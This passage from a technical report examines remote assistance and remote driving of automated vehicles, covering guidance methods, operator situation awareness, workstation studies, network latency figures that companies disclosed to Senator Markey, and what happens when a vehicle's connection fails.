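| Workload, 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.06 | 7.95 | 9.74 |
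| Usability, 0–100 (higher is better) | 82.47 | 65.16 | 58.48 |
| Deviation from the lane centre, weighted by progress (lower is better) | 95.74 | 131.79 | 129.71 |
| Usefulness (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Satisfaction (lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |

Path planning was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure in the table, and participants ranked it first. The paper's abstract reports "lower satisfaction" with path planning, but this appears to be a misreading of the scale, on which a lower score means a more satisfied user.

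Part of path planning's advantage came from the design of the test. Without zooming out, participants needed at least three selections to guide a vehicle through the site, compared with seven waypoint inputs or ten drawn trajectories. The gap might have been smaller if each input had covered the same distance. The software also always offered at least one suitable path, which a real ADS may not be able to do in the places where it requests help. Colley and colleagues accept this and recommend path planning as the default, with waypoints for when no suggested path works. They did not simulate latency, so the study cannot show how the three methods would compare over a poor connection.

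The specialists in Brecht and colleagues' workshop rated a wider range of modalities without using them. At the Technical University of Munich, they watched simulated scenes of five situations and scored each modality for speed, risk from operator error, robustness to network problems, controllability and mental demand. Direct control came first for controllability and last on the other four criteria. They ranked perception modification best for speed, network robustness and mental demand.

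Two of the five situations resemble the coned-off lane, but the specialists ranked the modalities very differently for each. For a vehicle parked in the lane beside a solid centre line, choosing a path and perception modification tied for first, ahead of every form of remote driving. For an unmapped construction site where the ADS could not detect the lanes marked by the cones, shared control ranked first, waypoints second and perception modification last.

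The best form of guidance at the cones therefore depends on why the car has stopped. An approval or a choice of paths should be enough if the ADS has recognised the closure and lacks only permission to cross the line, but the operator has to supply the route if the ADS cannot work out where the cones lead.

Heavy oncoming traffic would make remote driving more attractive. For a left turn across a busy lane, the specialists ranked shared control first and direct control second, and half of them thought perception modification could not solve the problem. Brecht and colleagues conclude that remote driving suits scenes that keep changing, require negotiation with other road users or involve many decisions in a row, while remote assistance suits a visible, static problem or a fault in one identifiable part of the ADS. They recommend combining shared control, a choice of paths and perception modification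 in one system.

Both groups ranked trajectory guidance last, the specialists partly because they assumed it had no collision avoidance. In the simulation by Colley and colleagues, it performed worst even with collision avoidance, so the effort of drawing the trajectory is probably a large part of the problem.

Operator sequence diagrams show how an operator might move from one form of guidance to another during an incident. Each diagram has a column for every party, such as the computer system, the passenger, the operator and emergency crews, with arrows that follow the event from one to the next. Human-factors specialists drew such diagrams for eight incidents, including a collision, disruptive weather and a passenger's medical emergency. Remote driving appeared rarely, and only after other kinds of help had failed. Operators mostly gave the vehicle instructions and talked to people.

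In the weather diagram, the operator must decide whether to plan a new route for the vehicle or drive it remotely, and must keep reviewing that decision until the software can take over again. The incidents in the diagrams are imagined, and the passenger always cooperates. The diagrams also show the number of tasks but not how long each one takes, so one period of remote driving could occupy an operator for longer than giving several instructions.

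### Low-speed tools at Waymo and Tesla

Most of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey rule out any direct control. Aurora's trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, according to Interiano. May Mobility's operators have no access to those controls either, and Motional writes that its ADS "cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator". Motional's operators may still direct a car to move or to stop safely near an emergency scene, but the ADS decides how. Zoox and Nuro also write that their staff do not drive the vehicles.

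Waymo has a tool that comes closer to driving. It is for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, where other traffic could hit it. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo said in its letter of 17 February 2026 that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

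Tesla gives its operators more control. According to Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026, they can change a car's path and issue commands, including a "nudge" that moves it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. As a last resort, they may take direct control for a limited time, but only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access. The software then caps the speed at 10 mph. The letter's cybersecurity section gives a slightly stricter condition, that direct input must begin from a standstill.

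Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. It says such cases are rare but gives no count.

At Waymo's 2 mph limit, a car would spend more than half a minute in the oncoming lane just to pass the 30 metres of cones. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, it would take about seven seconds. Waymo's tool suits the short move onto a shoulder that the company built it for, but it would be a poor way to get around an obstruction. Tesla's direct control could get a car past the cones, but a car moving at 10 mph could also seriously injure a pedestrian.

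### Whether these tools still count as assistance

Tesla's direct control counts as remote driving under J3016, whose definition sets no minimum speed. Tesla's statement that its vehicles "are not remotely driven under normal operations" does not rule this out. Having the tool does not by itself lower the car's level of automation, for the same reason that SAE's campus delivery vehicle remains Level 4.

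The nudge is harder to classify. If the operator only requests a short movement and the ADS checks that the way is clear, the nudge works like any other command. If the car moves just because the operator pressed a button, the operator is driving it in small steps. Tesla's letter gives examples of safeguards for remote actions, including limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition. Obstacle detection is not among these examples, but the list may not be complete.

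Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, and describes the shoulder tool directly after that statement. The tool could reasonably be called assistance, because the operator sends a prompt to a stopped car instead of holding a wheel, and the car moves too slowly to require the quick reactions that make driving over a network difficult. But a fixed steering angle probably replaces the path that the ADS would normally plan. If the operator chooses the angle and starts the car, they are performing part of the driving task, even at low speed.

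The more important question is whether the ADS or the operator would stop the car for someone standing on the shoulder. If the ADS still detects hazards and can brake for them, the operator has little more control than someone who places a waypoint a few metres ahead. If only the operator can stop the car, the operator has taken over detecting and responding to hazards, and is driving remotely at 2 mph. Waymo states in general terms in its letter that the ADS remains in control during remote assistance, but does not describe what the ADS does while this tool is in use.

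In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the work of Waymo's operators to assess whether it met the definition of remote assistance. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo follows the AVSC's best practice. Waymo does not say whether the audit covered the shoulder tool.

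## What the operator sees and needs to know

Operators have to understand what is happening around a vehicle they are not in before they can answer a question, draw a path or drive it remotely. A bus driver who reaches a blocked street has watched the traffic slow down and may have seen the crew put out the cones. An operator has to assess the same street without having seen any of this, perhaps seconds after helping another vehicle elsewhere in the city.

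### Joining a scene cold

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, point out that a driver builds up awareness over the journey, while an operator who "drops in" starts with none. In one experiment they reviewed, people had to watch traffic videos for 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce the positions of the cars on a three-lane road. They needed 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' speeds relative to their own car.

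Operators take much longer to understand a situation when they do not know why the vehicle has stopped. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles cited in the same review, they needed about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it requested help without giving a cause. The trials took place on several kinds of terrain, so the times may not apply to robotaxis on city streets.

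Operators also lack most of what a driver feels and hears. According to Mutzenich and colleagues, some remote drivers describe driving "deaf" or feeling as if they were playing a game. Not feeling the car move matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance, where the ADS controls the speed. Missing sound affects both, since an operator without audio cannot hear a siren behind the car or a worker shouting instructions.

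A flat camera image gives fewer clues to distance than a view through a windscreen, and *Revisiting Direct Control* lists further problems with darkness, sun glare, distortion at the edges and poor joins between neighbouring images. Letting operators aim the cameras can help them examine a detail, but they can also lose track of where a camera is pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned his robot's camera to the left for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead and drove the robot into the crowd.

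The operator has some advantages over a driver. Several cameras can show the front, sides and rear of the vehicle at once, and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, works in the dark.

### Three levels of awareness

The operator has to build up what researchers usually call situation awareness. The best-known definition comes from Mica Endsley, who developed her model with military pilots and divided awareness into three levels. People first perceive what is around them, then comprehend what it means for their goals, and finally project how the situation will develop.

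When a driverless car stops in front of a crowd standing in the road, the operator needs images sharp and wide enough to perceive the people, the kerb and any vehicles nearby. To comprehend the scene, the operator must work out why the people are there. Mutzenich and colleagues note that a driver might edge forward through pedestrians who are just blocking the road, but would know not to if they had gathered around a casualty. With sound or a recording of the previous minute, the operator could quickly find out which it is. To project what comes next, the operator has to see how people are moving and think about who else may arrive. If someone is hurt, an ambulance will probably need the space the car is occupying.

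How much awareness an operator needs depends on the form of guidance. To confirm that traffic cones close a lane, the operator only has to perceive and comprehend the scene. A remote driver also has to predict the movements of every nearby road user throughout the drive.

In practice, people do not work through the levels of situation awareness in order. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues showed ten British drivers eight videos filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each video stopped, the participants said aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Their answers mixed understanding and prediction. This seems natural, since someone who expects a parked van to pull out will look for a driver in the seat. However, the participants were not remote operators and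 did not have to act on what they saw. The researchers also removed the sound, because some participants might not have been able to hear it.

### The parts of a workstation

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype assistance workstation from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a desk with seven screens. The three in the top row show live video from the vehicle. The three below them show its technical condition, a list of requests and a map. The operator uses the seventh, a touchscreen at the bottom, to set waypoints or choose another route.

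A new request appears on the middle screen with the vehicle's identification number, its position and the problem. When the operator clicks "Accept", the request moves to a list of current tasks, and the workstation shows more details and a suggested action, such as "Give Clearance" or "Set Waypoints".

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* describes a design from the Technical University of Munich that fits everything on one monitor. Vehicle data appear over the part of the image that shows the bonnet, and most other information runs along the top edge, where it covers less of the road. The display's tint changes from green to blue when the vehicle needs human input.

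Mutzenich and colleagues report that map-based displays give people a better sense of where a vehicle is, while video-based displays improve their awareness of its immediate surroundings. They recommend combining the two. They also warn that detailed maps may not include recent changes to the road, so a map is least reliable where new road works have stopped a vehicle.

Many workstations also show the ADS's model of the scene. Motional, Zoox and the former robotaxi company Cruise have placed an abstract drawing of the road and detected objects beside the video, and Motional's version includes traffic lights. The DLR prototype's design shows the vehicle's planned path. An operator who can see both the objects and the path may understand at a glance that the car has stopped because an object is blocking its path.

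Researchers disagree about how useful a view from above is. *Revisiting Direct Control* compared three displays in a field test in which 18 people, mostly students, remotely drove a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course about 40 metres long. The displays showed only camera images, only lidar data, or front video combined with a lidar view from above. Participants finished fastest with the combined display and gave it the best usability rating, 77.9 out of 100. An earlier study with 150 people had found that a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. Participants in that study only watched, and a view from above is particularly useful for steering between obstacles, as people did in the field test. Remote assistants spend most of their time looking and deciding, so the earlier result may be more relevant to them.

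Each element added to the display takes attention away from the rest. Researchers who interviewed specialists listed 80 pieces of information an operator might need, then cut the list to the 20 they considered essential. The Munich team asked nine specialists to rate 57 elements as necessary, nice to have or irrelevant at each stage of an exchange. It then designed one version of its display to show less information while the vehicle drives itself and more when the operator has to help.

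### When the display repeats the vehicle's mistake

The ADS's drawing of detected objects saves the operator from searching the whole video image, but it includes the software's perception errors. In one of DLR's test scenarios, a vehicle stops because the ADS mistakes a puddle reflecting the surrounding buildings for an obstacle. In a British trial that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, a vehicle treated a cloud of exhaust smoke as a solid object. The drawing would show the puddle or the smoke just as it shows a real obstacle. Operators can correct such mistakes fairly easily, because the drawing shows them where to look and the video shows what is there.

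An object that the ADS has missed is more dangerous because it has no symbol on the drawing, so operators who check the symbols one by one can easily miss it too. Live video is their only protection, provided they look at the whole image before the marked objects.

People can also feel well informed while relying entirely on a machine's interpretation. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were. Their 18 participants monitored a simulated car and drone as up to three other vehicles or drones converged on them at 15 metres per second. They used screens alone, the vest alone with the screens off, or both. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, even when the screens were off, and did not report a higher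 workload.

Because the simulation placed the hazards, the vest could presumably indicate them without error. With a real vehicle, it would vibrate only for hazards the sensors had detected. The questionnaire also asked people to rate their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings are more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge. A vest could usefully supplement the video, but this result is a poor reason to trust people's feeling that they understand a scene.

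### How quickly people handle simple requests

Schrank and colleagues tested DLR's seven-screen workstation with 41 people and analysed the results of 34, because technical faults had spoiled the data for the other seven. The 34 were engineering graduates aged 23 to 31, with the professional background that German law requires of a "technical supervisor", its term for the remote assistant. They solved three simulated problems: clearing the vehicle to drive through a puddle, setting waypoints around a parked car and choosing a new route when a road was closed.

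The researchers added a memory test to imitate the strain of a second task, such as dealing with another vehicle. A voice read out a digit every five seconds, and participants had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. The table gives averages for the three problems.

| Measure | No memory test | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
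| Time from acceptance to solution | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Participants took about half a minute after acceptance to deal with the puddle, and 45 to 54 seconds for each of the other two problems. Workload rose with both memory tests, but awareness dropped significantly only with the harder one. Participants rated the workstation's usability at 76 out of 100.

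Schrank and colleagues conclude that extra mental load slows operators down, but the evidence is mixed. Participants were faster with the easier memory test than with none, and only the difference between the two memory tests was statistically significant. The trials without a memory test always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the delay in the later trials. Practice is a weaker explanation for the drop in awareness, because it should have raised awareness.

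The times are probably close to the best an operator could achieve, because the experimenter had already guided participants through all three problems and they knew a request was coming. The workstation also suggested the type of action that would solve each problem. The study shows that people can process routine requests at this workstation, but it didn't test whether they would notice a wrong suggestion, since none of the problems required them to.

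### Watching a fleet of trucks

A simulator study at the truck maker Scania gave participants a more varied job. After about 15 minutes of introduction and practice, fifteen people from the company, aged 25 to 55, each supervised ten automated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They kept the trucks evenly spaced and dealt with events along the route. Eight of the participants developed automated driving functions, three worked on remote operation, and only one was a control room operator, at a test facility.

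In one event, a bathtub blocked part of the road and the operator had to let the truck cross the side line. In others, the operator had to drive through a puddle, steer a truck to a loading dock or bring a truck with faulty sensors to a safe stop. Participants described their thoughts aloud during the session, which lasted about 90 minutes, and rated their workload after each event.

The ratings varied widely from person to person, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the events. The interviews were more informative. Participants found the loading dock stressful because they could not see enough around the truck. The simulator had extra camera views, but they were at the monitoring and assistance desk, a short distance from the driving desk. Such views are of little use to an operator who has to leave the controls to see them, and participants hardly used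 them while at the driving desk.

Participants preferred a simple diagram of the time gaps between trucks to the map, because their task was to keep the traffic even, and slow-moving trucks that are close together on a map can still be minutes apart. A display designed around the operator's task may work better than one that reproduces the geography. A robotaxi operator dealing with a blocked lane could need a quite different display.

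Several participants missed incoming alerts. Each alert appeared at the top of the screen with a red border and a sound. It disappeared from there after a few seconds but remained in two lists. A fifth event, road works that slowed the trucks, produced no alert. Participants could notice it only from the growing delays, and had more difficulty working out the cause. Some participants also accepted the system's suggestions without much concern about whether they were right.

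### An alert that held people back

Bogg and Birrell studied operators who only monitored vehicles. In their simulation, 24 people watched between three and nine vehicles at a time on a single 50-inch screen, in four 15-minute trials. Each vehicle appeared as a video with a coloured border, a text message and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. When participants thought a vehicle was stuck, they called another operator to help it.

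The border was green while the vehicle was moving. It usually turned amber after the vehicle had been stopped for ten seconds, and it turned red if the vehicle could not determine whether it could move again. To test the amber alert, the researchers left it out during the last event for one vehicle in each trial. Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

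Bogg and Birrell explain this by a human urge to act and to resolve what is unfinished, which the alert eases by suggesting that the vehicle is aware of its situation. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions defined amber as a stop that the vehicle predicted would be temporary, so participants who left an amber vehicle alone were doing what they had been taught. They may also have suspected a fault when the familiar signal did not appear. Each participant saw only four events without the alert, always at the end of a trial, so the study cannot show how people would behave with a display that never had one.

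The alert also made participants less likely to help vehicles that really were stuck. A company that adopted it to prevent needless interruptions would have to accept some longer delays or find another way to detect those vehicles.

The text messages had an even stronger influence. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. Following the messages is efficient if they are accurate, but these results suggest that people watching a fleet may add little protection when a vehicle reports its condition incorrectly.

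Longer stops led to more interventions, whatever the reason for the stop. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The participants could not see inside the vehicle, and one said that doubts grew as time passed without news. Participants suggested an interior camera or messages about the passengers' progress. Either would give operators a reason to wait and, unlike a coloured border, help them notice when something had gone wrong.

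### What the simulations leave open

In all three studies, a mistake could not hurt anyone. Real operators may be more cautious and therefore slower, or may become careless after thousands of uneventful requests. The researchers also chose the events in advance and made them frequent enough to fill a short session. In a real control room, the mix of problems changes as the software improves, and some problems will be new to everyone on duty.

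The choice of participants also limits the results. Scania's staff included developers of automated trucks, who probably know better than most operators why such a truck stops. They might also judge their employer's ideas more kindly, although they criticised many details. DLR's young engineers were unusually interested in technology. Tests with these groups can't show how well a workstation suits experienced operators recruited for the job, who would also have far more than a few hours of laboratory practice.

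### Attention over a shift

Some of Scania's participants said they were bored after an hour and a half, and several expected the work to become dull eventually. People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. As the vehicles improve, operators have less to do and get less practice, but they still have to concentrate at once when a request arrives.

Schrank and colleagues cite a 2016 rail accident in Bad Aibling, Germany. A train controller was distracted by a game on his phone, and two trains collided on a single-track line, killing twelve people. His job was similar to a remote operator's, in that long quiet periods could end in a decision that affected people elsewhere.

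Waiting for requests is easier than watching video feeds, because a sound or message can bring the operator's attention back. This helps only if the alert is hard to miss, and Scania's participants asked for alerts that stay on the screen until someone confirms them. Operators still have to find problems that trigger no alert, such as the road works.

During busy periods, an operator in a pool may help a car at a construction site, then one behind an ambulance, then one with a door left open, and must understand each scene from scratch. If twenty requests came in an hour and each took 29 seconds to understand, as in the field trials with a stated cause, the operator would spend almost ten minutes of that hour getting oriented. Mutzenich and colleagues reviewed studies of remotely operated robots, which found that operators stopped all other tasks for up to 30% of their time to gain or regain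 awareness.

Participants in Scania's study found switching between monitoring, assistance and driving a natural part of the work, although the researchers had expected it to be tiring. But the trucks all used the same route and participants could follow them throughout the session, so they didn't have to learn a new place each time they changed tasks. An operator who moves between unrelated streets lacks that advantage and would probably benefit from a short replay of the moments before each stop, shown with the reason for the request. None of the three studies compared operators with and without such a replay.

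## Delay, lost connections and stopping safely

Video reaches the operator slightly late, and anything the operator sends back takes more time to reach the vehicle. A delay of a fraction of a second can spoil a steering correction in remote driving. In remote assistance, the seconds an operator spends looking and deciding usually matter more than network delay.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a remote driver has to brake for a pedestrian. A camera captures the scene, and an onboard computer compresses the video to fit through a mobile connection. The network carries it to the control room, where another computer decodes and displays it. The driver notices the pedestrian, decides to stop and presses the pedal. The command then travels back to the vehicle, and the brakes take a moment to respond.

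One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel in one direction between vehicle and operator, and round-trip latency covers both directions. Neither includes the operator's response time, which runs from when the information appears until the operator enters an answer or moves a control. Engineers also measure "glass-to-glass" latency, from the camera lens to the operator's screen, which includes compression and display as well as transmission.

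In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured several of these parts with a real car on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City. Video took 202 milliseconds (ms) on average to get from the camera to the screen, and sometimes more than 300 ms. Sending a command and receiving the car's acknowledgement took only 47 ms, so handling the video probably caused most of the delay. The car could take up to 750 ms to carry out a steering command, mainly because of its steering mechanism.

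Testouri and colleagues consider their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). They used a smartphone as the car's modem and a fairly standard video setup, so purpose-built equipment might do better. They measured the video delay by filming two clocks, a method they estimate was accurate to about 50 ms.

### How far a vehicle travels during a delay

The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in a quarter of a second. In half a second, it travels about 6.7 metres at 30 mph and 14.5 metres at 65 mph.

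The driver's response time adds to this. If a driver takes one second to react at 30 mph, the car travels 13.4 metres before they touch the brake, whether they are in the car or at a desk. With half a second of technical delay as well, the car travels about 20 metres before it starts to slow down.

The simplest remedy for delay is to drive more slowly. Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023), describes software that recommends a lower speed as latency rises, accounting for braking distance, curves and the vehicle ahead. A slower car travels less far during a delay, but it can itself be a hazard on a fast road.

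### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

Writers on remote driving often cite 300 ms as the point at which delay becomes a problem. The figure comes from a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and five colleagues, reprinted in Neumeier's thesis. Twenty-eight licensed drivers drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between other vehicles. They did each task with no added delay, then with 150 or 300 ms added in each direction, which made round trips of 300 or 600 ms. The simulator itself added about 67 ms.

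| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in the slalom | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Largest steering angle in the slalom | 23.8° | 28.0° | 35.0° |
| Speed on the winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Speed while parking | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Self-rated workload (higher is harder) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

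In the slalom, participants drove significantly slower and steered more sharply even with the shorter delay. On the winding road, they drove significantly slower only with the longer delay. Workload rose significantly with each increase in delay. Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 300 ms is sufficient for skilled and trained operators, although he tested ordinary drivers.

The parking result offers only limited support for remote driving at very low speed. None of the differences were significant, but participants turned the wheel to its 35-degree limit even without a delay, so this measure could not show any further effect. The researchers did not analyse lane keeping in this task either.

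In this study, 300 ms is both the round-trip time of the shorter delay and the one-way time of the longer delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the study as evidence that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but doesn't specify which delay it means. The study assessed driving by speed, steering, braking and position on the road. These measures show that people drove less smoothly under delay, but not how many more crashes they would have had.

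### Later evidence on delay and video quality

In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) tested delay together with poor video. Their 25 participants drove a simulated route with hazards such as a rolling box, pedestrians leaving a bus and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and compressed the video moderately or heavily. Each participant also drove once with no added delay and much better video.

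Participants made more steering corrections with the longer delay, but their average speed hardly changed. With heavily compressed video, they crashed about 2.3 times as often with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but there were so few crashes that this difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.6). The paper also reports that drivers' hearts beat faster under strain, but some of the heart measurements are hard to rely on because they change in one direction in the text and the other in the table.

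Even in the best condition, drivers saw the result of turning the wheel on the screen about 413 ms later. This delay was already above Neumeier's limit, so the study cannot show how people would have driven with a fast connection. With 300 ms added and the better of the two compressed videos, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. But at the same speed, a longer delay leaves a driver less room to stop, so this result is not necessarily reassuring.

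Stronger compression helps video get through a weak connection, but in an earlier experiment that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues review, people took significantly longer to react when the image was badly degraded. Compressing video too heavily could therefore slow the driver's response enough to cancel out the network benefit.

Earlier studies cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) suggest that people tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. This is plausible because drivers can learn to compensate by steering slightly early only if they know how early to steer. Neumeier could not confirm that variable delays are worse, but his participants drove with varying delay on a different road, which he warns may have affected the comparison.

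### What experienced remote drivers report

Most participants in these experiments had only a short practice drive. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied people who drive remotely for a living. They collected questionnaires from 16 drivers at five companies and interviewed four drivers.

Latency remained the biggest challenge for the 16 remote drivers even after they had adapted to the job. Some felt used to the work after one or two drives, while others needed a couple of months. One estimated that it took about 500 kilometres. Eleven found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and none found it less stressful.

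A delay remains just as long after a driver gets used to it. One driver said stressful situations were much like those in normal driving, "but your reaction times are slowed". Drivers said they always drove more defensively when driving remotely than they would in the car. This could partly make up for the delay, but simulator participants have less reason to drive defensively because they know that nobody can get hurt.

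The drivers considered mobile networks in major cities good enough for their work at normal speeds below 35 mph. They thought the vehicle's maximum speed should adjust automatically to the connection quality. One driver doubted that 4G was suitable for highway speeds. Another concern was gaps in 5G coverage, which might make a backup 4G connection necessary.

When the connection was lost completely, the vehicle could carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, but a driver could still feel "completely disempowered" until communication returned. One driver found a separate telephone link useful for speaking to passengers or police during such a loss.

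Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, and Hardin and colleagues report that some drivers hesitated to take part in a study that could show their industry in a bad light. The study also included only people who drive vehicles, not remote assistants, who may care much less about a short delay.

### What the companies disclosed

Five of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned gave latency figures, some in their letters and others in later correspondence with his office.

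| Company | Latency reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Median one-way: about 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad |
| May Mobility | Generally 100–140 ms from vehicle to control room; worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms one-way |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Waymo reports a median, so half of its messages take longer, and it does not say how much longer. Zoox reports a worst case, which cannot be compared with another company's typical value. Some companies may also leave out the time needed to compress and display video. Motional probably includes it, since its delay is much longer in the direction that carries the images, as it was in Luxembourg.

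Motional's two figures add up to 380 ms, and Waymo's median for centres abroad implies a round trip of about 500 ms. Both exceed the limit Neumeier considered acceptable for remote driving, but neither company uses these connections to drive cars in traffic.

Tesla's missing figure matters more because its operators may take direct control at up to 10 mph. If the full delay, including the operator's reaction, were one second, a car at that speed would travel about 4.5 metres before responding to a hazard only the operator had noticed. Tesla's letter also gives no threshold for the connection check its cars make before accepting commands.

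### When an answer arrives too late

Remote assistance involves a different, longer delay. Senator Markey asked the companies how long a person takes to start dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's input. Most answers covered only transmission time. Waymo came closest to answering, writing that a reply arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the operator's review. It did not give a worst case, and the delay was presumably much longer on the day of the San Francisco power cut.

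Suppose an operator takes five seconds to confirm that a lane is clear. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers about 34 metres in that time. If the operator works abroad instead of in the United States, Waymo's median delays imply another 0.2 seconds for the round trip, in which the cyclist covers a further 1.3 metres. The operator's answer could be dangerously out of date wherever they work, and a faster network would do little to prevent that.

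Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that latency can make advice unsafe too, because an operator may respond to a scene that has already changed. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The office also asks whether an outdated picture contributed when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it wrong information, but offers no evidence that it did.

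The companies reply that advice does not have to arrive in time to prevent a collision. Waymo says remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than its own remote assistance, and Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. Interiano makes the same argument about Aurora's trucks. May Mobility has a more specific safeguard that prevents its vehicles from carrying out expired commands.

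The companies are right that a few hundred milliseconds matter much less for advice than for steering, but their reply is weaker when the advice depends on facts the ADS cannot check itself. If the ADS requested help because it could not interpret a worker's hand signals, it may also miss a change from "go" to "stop". An expiry time would help only if it were shorter than the time the signal might take to change.

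For remote assistance, the more useful measure would be how old the operator's view of the scene is by the time the vehicle acts on the operator's answer. A company could publish the typical age, and the age for the slowest one per cent, for each kind of request.

### What happens when the connection fails

A lost connection is less urgent in remote assistance because the ADS is already driving. Waymo's cars can continue to a suitable place and pull over. The company also tells operators to escalate the problem if latency becomes significant. Zoox says its robotaxis can operate fully without a connection and pull over by themselves. If a Motional car loses its connection during an exchange, it moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Nuro's vehicles have backup connections and come to a "safe state" if all of them fail.

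The senator's office sees these designs as a sign that the vehicles depend on their operators. Motional describes its response as a precaution that also helps it keep track of the fleet. Both can be true, since a car that stops safely by itself may still need an operator to finish the trip.

Remote driving leaves less time to respond to a lost connection. The vehicle has to detect that commands have stopped arriving, and at 30 mph it travels 6.7 metres for every half second this takes. If it brakes hard at every brief interruption, the car behind may hit it. Returning control to the ADS may not work, because the ADS may have needed a remote driver for a scene it could not handle. It might still be able to stop safely if it can detect what is around it.

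Where the vehicle stops is just as important, because a stop in its own lane can count as a minimal risk condition. Such a stop may only hold up traffic on a quiet street. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph needs roughly 100 metres to react and stop, and may not see a stationary vehicle just beyond a bend in time. Stopping on a railway crossing or in a tunnel could be more dangerous than driving a little further.

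An immediate stop can also prolong the loss of connection, because a vehicle that stops in a short gap in mobile coverage stays there, when driving on might restore its signal within seconds. Driving on makes sense only while the ADS can still drive reliably, which is more likely after a network fault than after a sensor failure. If a network fails across a whole district, many vehicles may try to stop at once, and there may not be enough suitable places.

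Waymo's shoulder tool and Tesla's direct control both need a working connection. If a car stops in a live lane because it lost its connection, operators cannot use either tool until the signal returns, and someone may have to go and move the car by hand.

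## When the operator or the vehicle is wrong

Remote operators can give wrong answers even when the connection is good. Companies that use remote assistance rely on the ADS to reject unsafe advice. But in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on an operator's wrong answer and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### Who has the final say

Six of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey leave the final decision on whether and how the vehicle moves to the ADS. The table summarises the companies' answers on this point.

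| Company | What the ADS can do with an operator's input |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Use or reject it, and refuse unsafe paths |
| May Mobility | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Carry it out only if that is safe at the time |
| Nuro | Override it if it could create a safety risk |
| Zoox | Decide whether and how to carry it out |
| Aurora | Act on it only if it can find a safe way to do so |
| Tesla | Grant or withhold direct control; the letter mentions no general power to reject advice |

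Tesla's operators have more authority than those at the other companies. When the ADS requests help, they are responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression" and may change the car's path. They can also drive the car directly, up to the speed cap, but only if the ADS grants them control.

In some arrangements the operator also has a veto. If an ADS needs approval to cross a solid line, the car crosses only if the operator approves and the ADS also determines that crossing is acceptable. When the operator only answers a factual question, they don't directly control what the car does next. But the ADS may have no better source for the missing fact, so the operator's answer effectively settles it.

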